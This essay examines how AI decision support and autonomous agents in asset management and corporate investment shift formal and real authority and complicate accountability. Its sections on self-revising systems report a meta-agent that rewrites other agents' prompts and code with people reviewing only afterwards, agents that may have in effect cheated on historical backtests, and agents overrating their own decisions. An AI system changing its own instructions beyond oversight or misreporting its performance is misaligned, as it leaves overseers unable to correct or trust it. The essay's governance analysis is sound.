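# How AI decision support changes accountability in organisational investment decisions

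## How organisations decide on investments and who answers for them

When an organisation invests, it commits its own money or its clients', and several people usually share the decision. A pension scheme hires an asset manager to buy shares and bonds with its members' savings. A manufacturer spends its own cash on a factory, hoping to earn it back. Both organisations split the work so that the person who proposes an investment does not also approve it, and each person involved can be asked to explain their part.

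Organisations have long made investment decisions through a chain of people, and AI systems now do some of that work. AI decision support produces forecasts, rankings, recommendations or scenarios (descriptions of possible futures and their financial consequences) for a decision that a person formally takes. An AI agent uses software tools to carry out several steps towards a goal without a human instruction for each step.

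### A share purchase

Suppose a pension scheme has given an asset manager £500 million to invest in shares. The scheme's trustees, who look after the money for its members, have agreed an investment policy statement with the manager. The statement sets the fund's objectives, the assets it may hold and its risk limits.

An analyst who covers shipping companies thinks one is undervalued. She forecasts its earnings and debts, writes a memo recommending a purchase, and answers to the head of research for the quality of both. The memo goes to the portfolio manager, who has authority to buy and sell for the fund within agreed limits. He weighs the purchase against other uses of the money and proposes a holding of £15 million, or 3% of the fund. He files a note of his reasons and answers to the chief investment officer for the fund's performance.

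The risk team then works out how the purchase would affect the whole fund. It may find, for example, that the fund already owns two port operators that would fall in the same slump. The team records any objection and reports to a chief risk officer outside the portfolio manager's line of command, so the manager cannot punish it for objecting. At this firm, any holding above 2% also needs approval from the investment committee, which decides on investments and the allocation of money. The committee questions the portfolio manager, votes, and keeps minutes. Compliance staff check the trade against the policy statement and the law. They use software that blocks forbidden orders, but do most of their checking after the trade, and they report breaches to senior management and the board. Every quarter the firm explains its results to the trustees, who can take the money elsewhere and who answer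 to the scheme's members.

Details vary between firms, but the general pattern matches the one in CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion post on a blog for investment professionals. Portfolio managers propose, risk teams challenge, committees approve, and compliance reviews after the fact. According to the post, the questions for any material trade are who approved it, why, and on what assumptions. Firms can answer these questions under the traditional process because each step leaves a document with somebody's name on it.

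### A new factory

In a company, an investment proposal starts with a project sponsor, typically a manager whose division wants the money. Say she runs a drinks business and wants a £40 million bottling plant. Her business case sets out expected sales, building costs and the alternatives, and she answers to the head of her division for delivering it.

Finance staff, who answer to the finance director, test her figures. Their usual yardstick is net present value, which converts each future year's cash into today's money and subtracts the initial cost:

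NPV = −C₀ + Σ CFₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here C₀ is the cost, CFₜ the cash the plant brings in during year t, and r the return the company requires. If the plant earns £6 million a year for ten years and the company requires 8%, the net present value is about +£0.3 million and the project just passes. If it earns £5.7 million a year, the net present value falls to about −£1.8 million and the project fails. Because a 5% change in one forecast can reverse the result, the person with the right to approve a project (formal authority) can lack effective control over the decision (real authority), which tends to belong to whoever supplies the numbers.

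A capital committee of senior executives compares the plant with rival projects. The committee might be able to approve projects of up to £25 million and recommend larger ones to the board, recording its conditions in the minutes. The board decides on the larger projects, and its directors answer to shareholders, who can vote them out. Some companies compare the plant's results with the business case a few years after it opens, when the sponsor may have moved to another job.

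That delay is a bigger difference between the two settings than anything in the organisation chart. The market reprices the shipping shares every day, and the fund can sell them tomorrow. Building the plant can't be reversed, and the first reliable evidence of whether it was a good investment will take years to arrive.

### What it means to answer for a decision

In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. People often use "accountable" in the first sense, as a compliment meaning fair or conscientious. The second sense refers to an arrangement through which somebody can call an actor to account, and only this kind of accountability can be traced through a chain of decisions.

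Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct. The forum, which may be a superior, a court or an audit office, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens developed the definition for the institutions of the European Union, but it does not depend on public office. The portfolio manager is an actor when he explains the shipping trade to the chief investment officer, who is in turn an actor before the trustees. Bovens points out that people in the middle of a hierarchy are both actor and forum.

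The definition of accountability excludes several things that firms like to offer instead, such as transparency and control. A fund that publishes every trade is transparent, but it has not given an account unless a particular body has to examine the trades and ask about them. A 5% cap on any single holding is a form of control because it steers the portfolio manager in advance, whereas accountability begins when the manager has broken the cap and must explain why.

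Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them, arguing that an actor who faces no possible consequences is merely supplying information. Consequences can be informal or positive, so a bonus, a veto and a ruined reputation all count. This element matters a good deal when software contributes to decisions. An AI system can generate an explanation of a trade on request, and the firm can switch the system off if the explanation is poor, but that is closer to replacing a faulty instrument than to judging anyone's conduct. Someone with a job, a licence or money to lose must still answer to the forum.

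Responsibility is different, and the word has at least three meanings. Suppose the shipping company collapses and the fund loses its £15 million. The analyst had entered the company's debts in the wrong currency, which made the purchase look safe. She is causally responsible, and would be even if a data supplier had mislabelled the column and no reasonable person would have noticed. The head of risk is responsible in the sense of duty, because his job is to manage the fund's concentration in one industry, whether or not anything goes wrong. The portfolio manager is responsible in the sense of blame, because he had read a warning that the debt figures did not add up and could have acted on it, but bought anyway.

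Liability is a legal duty to pay, repair or accept a penalty. If the purchase also took the fund over the policy statement's cap on transport shares, and the contract requires the firm to make good losses from such breaches, the firm is liable regardless of whether any individual is to blame. The chief investment officer is accountable because he has to explain the loss to the trustees, even though he did not cause it and may deserve no blame.

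*An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen's description of accountability as a process that includes establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility. In the forum, here the trustees' meeting, people try to work out who caused the loss and who should have prevented it. The chief investment officer will have been accountable even if they fail to work this out.

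Outsiders often struggle to find out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct, a difficulty Bovens calls "the problem of many hands". Committee members arrive, adopt the organisation's habits, add a few ideas and often leave before anyone can tell whether the ideas worked. The result is a mix of what he calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The bottling plant whose sponsor left is a fair example.

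He describes four ways in which a forum can respond, and each has a counterpart in investment:

- A client can pursue the firm as a whole and leave it to sort out its own staff. This is corporate accountability.
- A regulator can start with the chief executive, who then questions the people below. This is hierarchical accountability.
- Trustees can hold every member of an investment committee answerable for its vote. This is collective accountability, which Bovens thinks suitable only in special circumstances, such as small bodies whose members decide together.
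- A disciplinary panel can judge each person on their own contribution. This is individual accountability, and he considers it morally the most adequate when it comes to sanctions.

Holding individuals accountable also requires the best records. If an AI system drafted the analyst's memo, a panel has to establish which figures she produced, which she checked and which she only forwarded, which it cannot do from the name on the memo alone.

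Bovens calls the opposite difficulty "many eyes". The portfolio manager answers to the chief investment officer for returns, to compliance for staying within the rules, and perhaps to a professional body for having an adequate basis for the trade. These forums apply different standards, so a trade can satisfy one and fail another.

### Judging the result or the reasoning

A forum can ask whether an investment made money or whether people chose it properly. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) defines pure outcome accountability as answering for what one delivers, with little regard for how, and pure process accountability as the reverse. Most real systems mix the two.

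Luck strongly affects investment results, which makes the choice awkward. A purchase with a 70% chance of gaining 20% and a 30% chance of losing 25% has an expected return of 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 25 = 6.5%. If those probabilities are sound, the purchase is a good decision even though it loses money three times in ten. An analyst who copies last year's forecast without reading it can appear skilled in a rising market.

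It can take decades to distinguish an investor's skill from luck. For example, a portfolio manager's skill might add 2 percentage points a year over the market index, while chance moves the result with a standard deviation of 6 points. If the results follow a bell curve, the manager still trails the index in about 37 years out of 100. After T years, the standard error of the average lead is 6/√T, so a client who wants the 2-point lead to equal two standard errors must wait until √T = 6, which takes 36 years, or most of a career.

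So there is an obvious case for judging the process, and the older psychological evidence seemed to support it. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on when having to justify oneself weakens a bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse. The experiments that Patil and colleagues summarise, drawing partly on that review, mostly favour process accountability. It made people less inclined to keep putting money into failing projects and better at estimating how likely their judgements were to be right, and they searched for information more thoroughly. One proposed explanation is that people who know a defensible method will protect them are under less stress than people who must simply be right, and so think less rigidly.

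However, Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps when people expect, before they decide, to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they do not know, and when they feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Investment committees seldom meet these conditions. The sponsor of the bottling plant, for example, usually knows what the chief executive thinks of it and has been arguing for it for a year.

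Patil and colleagues raise much the same doubt about the laboratory work. Participants under process accountability typically did not know what their judges counted as a good method, so they had to think broadly. Employees generally do know, so they can follow the approved template, reach a poor decision, and say that they did everything the procedure required. AI probably makes this worse, because a language model can write a memo that meets every item on a committee's checklist, which makes a well-made memo weaker evidence that anyone thought the decision through.

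A ten-month forecasting tournament further complicates the older view. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) had 1,850 people answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. They randomly assigned participants to be held accountable for accuracy, for the quality of their reasoning, or for both equally. Half of the reasoning score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as frequently updating forecasts, and half from other forecasters' ratings of the written justifications.

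Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the sum of squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. Someone who gives 75% to an event that then occurs scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the score was 0.28 for outcome accountability, 0.30 for the mixture and 0.33 for process accountability. A separate group with no accountability scored 0.41, though the researchers acknowledge that it was not well matched with the others. People under process accountability did, however, write explanations that were more useful to other forecasters.

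How far this carries over to investment depends on feedback. Forecasters who answered for accuracy received a score about three times a month. A portfolio manager with many positions gets similarly frequent but noisier feedback. A capital committee that approves four plants a decade gets results too late and too rarely to learn much from them. Both still need to be judged on process and results, because good records won't satisfy a client who has lost money for fifteen years, and a portfolio manager who breaks the fund's limits is still at fault if the investment makes a profit. But the slower the results, the more accountability should depend on being able to question the reasoning behind a decision.

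### Five roles for the person

How much reasoning a person can offer for a decision depends on their role in using the AI. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts AI agents by the user's role. In order of increasing AI autonomy, the roles are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, adopts the same five roles with small changes.

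| The person's role | Who does what | Investment example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person runs the work and uses AI as a tool for defined tasks. | An analyst asks for a summary of a shipping company's loan terms, then builds her own forecast. |
| Collaborator | The person and the AI plan and act together. | A finance analyst models demand for the bottling plant while the AI models energy costs, and she edits its work. |
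| Consultant | The AI leads the work and recommends. The person gives guidance and decides. | The AI builds scenarios and recommends a new mix of assets. The portfolio manager tells it to assume higher inflation, then chooses. |
| Approver | The AI prepares or starts actions. The person authorises the key steps. | The AI drafts the trades that would return a fund to its target weights, and the portfolio manager signs them off. |
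| Observer | The AI acts continuously within limits that people set in advance. The person monitors the results. | The AI rebalances the fund overnight, and the portfolio manager reads the log in the morning. |

At the "consultant" level of the Feng scale, the user is the consultant and the agent takes the initiative. The label is easy to misread because in ordinary business a consultant advises and the client decides, which suggests that the AI is the adviser. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts the Feng scale with an older one that does use the word this way, where the AI is the consultant and acts only when a person calls on it. Mills follows Feng but is not wholly consistent, since the executive summary has the human deciding while a later chart has the AI leading and the human giving guidance. Both can be true for an investment, where the AI leads the analysis and the portfolio manager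 steers it and still makes the formal decision.

The two versions differ more in what the observer can do. In Feng and colleagues, the observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. In Mills, people also set boundaries beforehand, and a firm's staff step in when the system goes outside those boundaries. Investment firms would recognise the Mills version because it resembles how a policy statement already works.

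Feng and colleagues argue that an AI system's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. Even a very capable system can be set to require approval before each trade. So if a portfolio manager has become an observer, someone in the firm chose that role for him, and an accountability forum can ask that person why.

Feng and colleagues think the approver role suits work with many low-stakes decisions, and they worry about people who approve without paying attention. But investment committees and boards make few decisions, nearly all of them large. They were approvers long before AI, receiving a finished proposal and saying yes or no. When AI takes over the drafting, their formal role may not change, but the analyst's does. She may move from operator to consultant, and the committee then questions someone who guided the work without doing it.

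The Mills Review is about consumer finance, and in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, the lawyers Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026) warn firms that deal mainly with professional clients not to assume that its findings apply to them. The roles apply more widely than the findings because they only describe who does what. They also help to identify the decision that somebody must explain. A CFA Institute post gives the hypothetical example of a portfolio in which an AI agent gradually builds up too much of one risk, although no single trade breaches a limit. An approver would have to explain the trades they signed off, but an observer would have signed off none, so the trustees would have to ask who set the limits and who was supposed to monitor the total risk.

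## Published designs for investment processes run with AI

People who act as approvers may see only the end of the work. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes a system of 44 AI agents that carries out every analytical step between a fund's investment policy statement and the memo used to seek a board's approval for a portfolio. The system handles strategic asset allocation, which divides a fund's money between broad classes such as American shares, government bonds and gold. The *Financial Analysts Journal* published the design in November 2026. Ang, Azimbayev and Kim founded a company in this business, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

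### From the policy statement to the board memo

The example policy statement lists 18 asset classes that the fund may hold. It sets a target return of 3% to 4% a year above inflation, expected volatility (the standard deviation of annual returns) of 8% to 12%, and a maximum fall of 25% from peak to trough. It also limits how far the fund's returns may differ from those of a 60/40 portfolio, which holds 60% shares and 40% bonds.

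A macro agent first classifies the economy as being in expansion, late in the cycle, in recession or in recovery, and every later agent receives that label.

A separate agent for each asset class then forecasts its return. For a class of shares, the agent runs six forecasting methods and calculates a weighted average of their results. A language model acting as a judge then picks one estimate or blends several, and gives written reasons. The judge must stay between the lowest and highest estimates, which is a loose constraint. For fast-growing American companies in March 2026, the published estimates ran from 3.2% to 13.3% a year. The average was 8.2%, and the judge chose 6.2% because the shares looked expensive.

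A covariance agent estimates how the asset classes move together, which determines how much risk a mixture of them carries. Using these shared inputs, 21 portfolio agents each build a competing portfolio. For example, one agent invests equally in every asset class, while others seek the highest expected return for the risk or ignore return forecasts and spread the risk evenly. A researcher agent proposes a method the system doesn't yet have.

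One of the 21, the "adversarial diversifier", has the job of disagreeing. If w is its portfolio, w̄ the average of the other portfolios and Σ the matrix of variances and covariances, it solves:

maximise (w − w̄)ᵀ Σ (w − w̄), subject to Sharpe(w) ≥ 0.75 × the highest available Sharpe ratio

The agent looks for the portfolio that differs most from the others while keeping a Sharpe ratio at least three-quarters as high as the best available. The Sharpe ratio is expected return above cash divided by volatility.

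A "chief risk officer" agent writes a standard risk report on each candidate portfolio but has no vote. Each portfolio agent reviews two rivals, one that uses a similar kind of method and one that doesn't, for 42 reviews in total. Each portfolio agent then ranks its top five portfolios, which receive from five points down to one, and flags one portfolio as the worst, which loses two points. The system combines the votes with a score for measurable qualities, and the top five agents revise their portfolios in response to the reviews.

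Finally, a "chief investment officer" agent combines the candidates into one recommended portfolio and writes the board memo. The memo covers the allocation and the reasons for it, the main risks, the changes since the last review, and whether the portfolio complies with the policy statement.

### The March 2026 run

In March 2026 the macro agent classified the economy as late in the cycle, with a risk of stagflation, and estimated a 25% to 35% chance of recession. The final portfolio held 44.9% in shares and 41.7% in bonds, with the rest in cash and real assets such as gold. The system forecast a return of 6.9% a year and volatility of 7.5%. In a simulation using market returns from 1996 to 2026, the system's portfolio had a smaller worst fall than the 60/40 portfolio (25.6% against 34.3%) but a slightly lower Sharpe ratio (0.39 against 0.41).

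That simulation shows how the chosen mix of assets would have behaved. It is not a backtest of the agents, which would test what they would have chosen in, say, 2007, using only the information available then. Ang and colleagues think a clean backtest is impossible with ordinary language models, because their training data includes text written after the events. A model trained on accounts of the 2008 crash can appear to predict it. Researchers could train a separate model on the text available at each date, but that takes enormous computing power.

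Shaw (2026), in *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried*, reports that the bank's AI agents beat the 60/40 portfolio every time on historical data, but its researchers could not rule out that the systems had in effect cheated. Ang and colleagues accept that only live results can show whether their system does better than people.

Two of the March figures don't quite fit the policy statement. Expected volatility of 7.5% is below the 8% to 12% band, and the simulated fall of 25.6% exceeds the 25% limit. Few clients would object to lower volatility, and the loss limit may apply only to future losses. But Ang and colleagues describe compliance with the policy as non-negotiable, so somebody has to decide whether these small deviations count as breaches. A board member who reads only the memo's statement on compliance leaves that judgement to the agent that wrote it.

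The vote also had limited influence on the final portfolio. The method that came first in the combined ranking received a weight of 3.1%. The method that came 19th out of 21, which holds assets in proportion to their market value, received the largest weight, 11.1%, because the chief investment officer agent chose a rule that favours portfolios close to the group average. Trustees who wanted to know why the fund held particular assets would learn more by asking about that rule than by reading the 42 reviews.

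### What the committee still decides

The board keeps its formal authority, since it can reject the memo. But it receives one finished portfolio, and what it knows about the alternatives comes from the system that rejected them. Boards have always depended on their staff in this way, but they could usually question an analyst who had built the forecast and might privately disagree with her boss about it.

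The adversarial diversifier only partly replaces a dissenting human analyst. It uses the same return forecasts as the portfolios it is meant to counter, so it can offer a different mix of assets but not a different view of the economy. If the macro agent's assessment of the economy is wrong, the error affects all 21 portfolios. A human analyst could question that assessment, for instance if she doubted that the economy was at the end of a cycle.

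CFA Institute's *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (2026), a blog critique with the same title as the paper, collects research on how such errors spread. Later agents tend to treat an earlier agent's mistake as fact, and reviewing agents tend to endorse what they review, particularly when they share an underlying model. All the agents in the March run used the same language model. They criticised each other, and 18 marked the adversarial diversifier as the worst candidate, but this is weak evidence of independent scrutiny because the designers built that agent to differ from the rest and expected the others to reject it.

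Ang and colleagues acknowledge both the shared-model problem and the danger that a committee will approve the memo without proper scrutiny. They place the main human contribution earlier, in the policy statement, which also lists the events that should return a decision to people. The tighter the limit on deviating from the 60/40 portfolio, the less freedom the agents have.

Azimbayev, the chief executive of Altbridge, writes on Substack as nazymaltbridge. In *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, he points out that a policy statement restricts how the system behaves but does not stop it being wrong about the world. A fund can comply with every limit and still be prepared for a decade very different from the one that follows. He says his own work has moved from writing investment memos to writing the policy that governs them.

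Other firms give people a larger role. Robeco's *Keeping control when tools can act* (2026) describes what the asset manager calls "governed delegation". The AI gathers documents, drafts a memo with links to its sources and flags inconsistencies. The analyst focuses on challenging the argument, and a person makes the portfolio decision. A companion piece, *The agentic research desk* (2026), warns that a polished memo can be dangerous if nobody can tell what the model wrote and what the analyst changed. It suggests keeping a record that includes the analyst's edits and the reviewer's name.

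The agents in the Ang design also leave a long record, since each one produces data files and a written report. But the design has no analyst to go through those files for the board, and a trustee with an hour to prepare will not read 21 risk reports. To challenge the memo, the board would need someone on its side with the time and skill to go through the files beforehand.

### Systems that rewrite their own instructions

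After each rebalancing, a meta-agent in the Ang design compares earlier forecasts with what markets did over the previous three years. It looks for agents that made systematic errors, then edits their prompts and Python code. It logs the evidence, reasoning and exact changes. People set the rules for this editing and review the log.

Azimbayev writes that the new version goes live over a weekend and that he learns on Monday what has changed. He therefore only observes the redesign, even if the board still approves the portfolio. The board might approve two memos in consecutive quarters without realising that different versions of the system produced them.

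Azimbayev also concedes that such a system can be harder to govern than a human manager, who can at least explain why she changed her mind. He would stress-test the meta-agent first, because an unlucky agent can easily look like a bad one. If chance affects results as much as it did for the portfolio manager in the earlier example, three years of data leave a standard error of about 3.5 points, enough to hide a real advantage of 2 points. The meta-agent can learn from 18 asset classes, but many of them rise and fall together. He says that safeguards such as minimum thresholds for making a change reduce the problem but don't remove it.

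A stricter approach prevents the system from changing some of its rules. Feng, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing*, tested this in Steward, a system whose nine agents traded American shares with no person involved in any trade. (This is a different Feng from the one behind the five user roles.) Each quarter, one agent may propose up to three short additions to other agents' prompts. Ordinary software checks and logs each proposal, and staff can undo a quarter's edits with one command. The proposing agent cannot edit the prompts of the two agents that enforce discipline, and the position limits are set in code that no prompt can change.

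The researchers ran Steward for 102 trading days from April to September 2026, using live prices and simulated money. It gained 5.0%, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 index gained 12.4%. During a 24.6% fall in semiconductor shares it lost only 0.3%, having sold its holdings in that industry in May. Five months is too short to separate skill from luck, but the trial did test how reliably the system assessed its own decisions. One agent graded 134 of 163 sales as correct. Feng and colleagues tracked later prices and found that the shares sold at the agents' discretion had earned about $800 by the time of sale, then rose by another $19,900. Most sales look premature in a rising market, but the shares sold by Steward's automatic stop orders gained only about $700 afterwards.

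The controls on editing worked as designed but missed a fault in the second proposed edit. The software rejected the first edit for being too long, and when the researchers then tried it on recorded inputs, they found that it would have changed almost nothing. The software accepted the second edit, which produced the intended behaviour in 5 of 20 replays and never produced it in cases where the edit didn't apply. But this edit relied on a count of past errors that the agent did not receive. Replaying old decisions can detect that kind of fault, which checks on an edit's length and location cannot, and each experiment cost less than $20. Investment committees have no equivalent because they can't rerun a past meeting with one paragraph of the memo removed.

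### Scenarios under constant revision

Scenario planning is older than any of these systems and used to be slow. Shell made it famous in the early 1970s, when its planners described a future in which oil producers restricted supply, and its leaders had thought that future through by the time of the 1973 embargo. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) explain in *Polyscene* that a typical workshop still brings together a few experts and produces three to five scenarios, and that organisations can't repeat it whenever conditions change.

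An analyst using the scenario software Polyscene specifies the actors, what each of them wants and which events can occur. The software then finds every distinct outcome that those events can produce within a set number of steps. In one test, its developers entered the state of several shipping routes on 1 January 2021 and asked what might happen to a manufacturer's stock of parts. The Suez Canal scenarios included a blockage, which happened that March, and a diversion of container ships away from the Red Sea, which began in December 2023. They did not include the factory stoppages of January 2024. The developers published the test in 2026, so hindsight may have influenced their list of possible events.

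The person who sets up a scenario generator has a lot of influence over the futures that a committee considers. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (Soleimani, 2025) measured that influence across 2,420 economic scenarios written by two language models. The wording of the prompt explained more of the variation in severity than any other factor. When Soleimani removed the suggested ranges from the prompt, one model's recessions became 1.6 percentage points milder. The severity of a scenario's narrative was only weakly related to the severity of its numbers, so a frightening narrative could accompany a mild forecast.

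Making scenarios easy to produce can also defeat the purpose of producing them. In UNSW BusinessThink's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI*, the management professor George Shinkle says that any manager with a phone now has tools that only specialists used to have. The article adds that AI often fails to capture why an organisation is creating scenarios. Shell's leaders gained from working through a disruption before it happened, and they would have gained much less from a file that software updated overnight.

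Traditional scenarios have no probabilities, and Polyscene does not rank its scenarios by likelihood either. An investment committee usually wants probabilities, because it can't calculate an expected value without them. If a system revises those probabilities continuously, the case for a project can change after the committee has voted.

Suppose a project costs £50 million and will return a present value of £90 million, £60 million or £20 million. The AI puts the probabilities at 30%, 50% and 20%, so the expected net value is:

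0.30 × 90 + 0.50 × 60 + 0.20 × 20 − 50 = +£11 million

The committee approves. Over the next four months the system revises the probabilities in equal steps until they reach 15%, 40% and 45%:

| Version | £90m outcome | £60m outcome | £20m outcome | Expected net value | Change since approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30% | 50% | 20% | +£11.0m | – |
| Month 1 | 26.25% | 47.5% | 26.25% | +£7.4m | −£3.6m |
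| Month 2 | 22.5% | 45% | 32.5% | +£3.8m | −£7.3m |
| Month 3 | 18.75% | 42.5% | 38.75% | +£0.1m | −£10.9m |
| Month 4 | 15% | 40% | 45% | −£3.5m | −£14.5m |

The committee approved the first row and should answer for its decision based on that row. But if the business case is a live document, anyone who opens it in month 4 will see the committee's approval attached to a project that loses money. Without a saved copy of the approved version, neither the committee nor anyone else can show whether the decision was reasonable at the time.

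It is less obvious who should have noticed the change. The sponsor sees the updates but wants her project to go ahead. Finance staff tested the original figures and may regard their work as finished. The company might have set up an automatic alert for any revision of more than £5 million. The alert would never go off if it compared each version with the one before, because every step is about £3.6 million, but it would go off in month 2 if it compared each version with the approved one.

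It should be up to the committee to reopen the decision, because it approved the spending and a sponsor shouldn't be able to cancel or confirm her own project. The members would first have to check whether the new probabilities reflect new information. In Soleimani's study, a repeat run of the same model produced different individual scenarios, although the overall risk figures hardly moved. The members would also have to ignore any money that the company can't get back. By month 4 the expected present value is £46.5 million, so if the company has already sunk £20 million and has £30 million left to spend, finishing the project is worth £16.5 million. The company should carry on once its unrecoverable spending passes £3.5 million, so a few weeks' delay in noticing the update could turn a project that it should have cancelled into one that it should finish.

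The system recorded every change, but nobody had the job of acting on the record. The company will struggle to hold any individual accountable for that delay unless someone had a duty to compare the current version with the approved one.

### Whether the decision has moved to the design of the system

CFA Institute's March 2026 post on AI trading concludes that arrangements of this kind move accountability to the design of the system. A portfolio manager who buys shares decides on that purchase, but when an agent rebalances a fund overnight, nobody decides on the individual trades. People made their decision earlier, when they chose the system's limits, thresholds and rules for calling in a human. A professional who needs a reasonable basis for an investment would therefore have to justify the way the system works, and investment committees would mostly decide where to allow autonomy. The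 main risk the post identifies is that staff could widen the limits to avoid overrides and never tighten them again.

Much of the evidence suggests that design choices shape results. Prompt wording determined most of the severity in Soleimani's scenarios, and the rule for combining portfolios mattered more than the agents' vote in the Ang design. The design also includes much that is not in the document trustees sign. The chief investment officer agent scores each candidate on six criteria, with 25% of the score for its simulated Sharpe ratio, 20% for how well it suits the state of the economy and 15% for compliance with the policy. Engineers, perhaps at an outside supplier, may choose weights like these. They are outside the usual chain from analyst to trustees, so they are accountable only if somebody is entitled to question them.

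The argument is also harder to apply when the system edits its own design, because the last human decision may be the choice of rules for making edits, which is only indirectly connected to any particular trade. Steward's fixed core helps by preserving a set of limits that people definitely chose. The Ang design keeps the policy statement under human control but allows much broader changes beneath it.

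In many firms, people still make the trading decisions. The post cites Man Group's AlphaGPT but describes it as generating, coding and testing trading ideas, which is research. It also cites BlackRock's Aladdin platform, which handles risk analysis and rebalancing for more than $21 trillion of assets, but doesn't establish how many trades go through without human approval. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the most plausible near-term arrangement is "bounded autonomy", in which AI agents work as supervised assistants within human decision processes. Angelo Calvello, in Institutional Investor's *Eighteen Months ago, I Wrote About How AI Agents Could Be Used*, reports that most of the managers he comes across who claim to use agents want efficiency and don't let them make investment decisions. His exception is Smart Wealth, a Swiss firm he advises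 unpaid, whose system he describes as deciding without human intervention.

Where a person still approves each trade, accountability for the design adds to accountability for the trade. The portfolio manager who buys the shipping shares can't excuse himself by blaming whoever configured the software. Some duties, such as watching a fund's total risk, also continue after the design is finished. The post describes accountability as spread across design, approval and oversight, which fits these cases better than its closing claim that AI "relocates" accountability. But spreading accountability also brings back the problem of many hands, now with engineers among the people involved.

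For an investment in a factory, the argument applies mainly to the updates. A committee still votes on a particular day to spend £50 million, and its members have to explain that vote. Someone separately decided what the alert compares, and the committee should be able to question that decision too.

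## What economic models and philosophy say about divided responsibility

People can keep formal authority, the right to make a decision, after they have lost real authority, the actual control over it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) builds a theory around this gap. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board and often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. A committee that approves a portfolio or factory plan proposed by an AI system also has formal authority, but how much real authority it keeps depends on what its members find out for themselves.

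### Approving what someone else has worked out

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal (here the committee) can choose one project or none, and an agent investigates the options and recommends one. Their interests overlap only partly. If the committee's favourite project is worth B to it, the agent's favourite is worth αB on average, where α is at most 1. The committee learns enough to judge the projects itself with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. Learning takes effort, which costs the committee g(E), so its expected payoff is:

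E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB − g(E)

The first term covers cases where the committee is informed and picks its own favourite project. The second covers cases where the committee is uninformed and accepts the agent's proposal. Accepting is rational because some projects would lose a lot of money, and a committee choosing without information might pick one of them. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e.

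The committee gains less from investigating for itself when the agent is well informed and has similar interests. As an invented example, suppose α is 0.7 and the cost of effort is ½BE², so the committee's best choice of E is 1 − αe. With a human analyst who is informed 60% of the time, the committee is informed 58% of the time and relies on her proposal in 25% of cases. If an AI that is informed 95% of the time replaces her, the committee is informed only 34% of the time and relies on the AI's proposal in 63% of cases. The committee's expected payoff still rises, from 0.59B to 0.72B, so giving up this control is in its interest and doesn't imply laziness.

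That conclusion depends on α, which the committee may misjudge. An AI system has no career to advance, so the interests that matter are those of the people who set it up. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that the gap between formal authority and actual control moves to whoever designs and configures the AI agent. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) adds that a system can gain real authority if it determines which options managers see and how the trade-offs are framed, even if managers still sign off.

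In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who often overrules an agent discourages him from investigating, so she may do better to hold back. This doesn't apply to AI, because rejecting its memos doesn't make later ones less thorough. That is a reason for a committee to question an AI's work harder than an analyst's. The committee's time is still limited, though. Aghion and Tirole note that directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to rubber-stamp it, and an AI that produces proposals quickly will make such overload more common.

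If a committee can't judge a proposal but knows that one of the options would lose money, it can still refuse to approve anything until the agent produces evidence that rules that option out. This works only with what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which other people can verify, such as a link to a shipping company's loan contract. An AI's statement that the shares look cheap doesn't qualify.

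They also describe "contingent delegation", in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can reverse the decision at a cost. This closely resembles the observer role. The principal steps in only when the gain exceeds the cost of reversal. Selling shares is cheap, so an observer of a share portfolio can correct many mistakes. An observer of a bottling plant's construction could formally stop it, but the gain would seldom justify the cost.

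*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that these theories largely predate AI systems that take part in decisions. One newer model, in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026), works out when an AI agent is cheaper than an employee at each level of a hierarchy, but it doesn't cover how decision rights and accountability are divided.

### When it pays to check

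A committee also relies on the people who work with the AI, and they have their own reasons for not checking it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task herself, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. She chooses d, the probability of delegating, and s, how much effort to put into checking. The task succeeds with probability:

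p = (1 − d) × p_w + d × [p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w]

Here p_w and p_a are the success rates of the worker and the AI, and φ(s) is the chance that the worker catches an AI error. When she catches one, she redoes the task herself. She weighs her own reward for success and penalty for failure against the effort involved. The organisation gains more from success than she does, loses more from failure, and bears only part of the burden of her effort.

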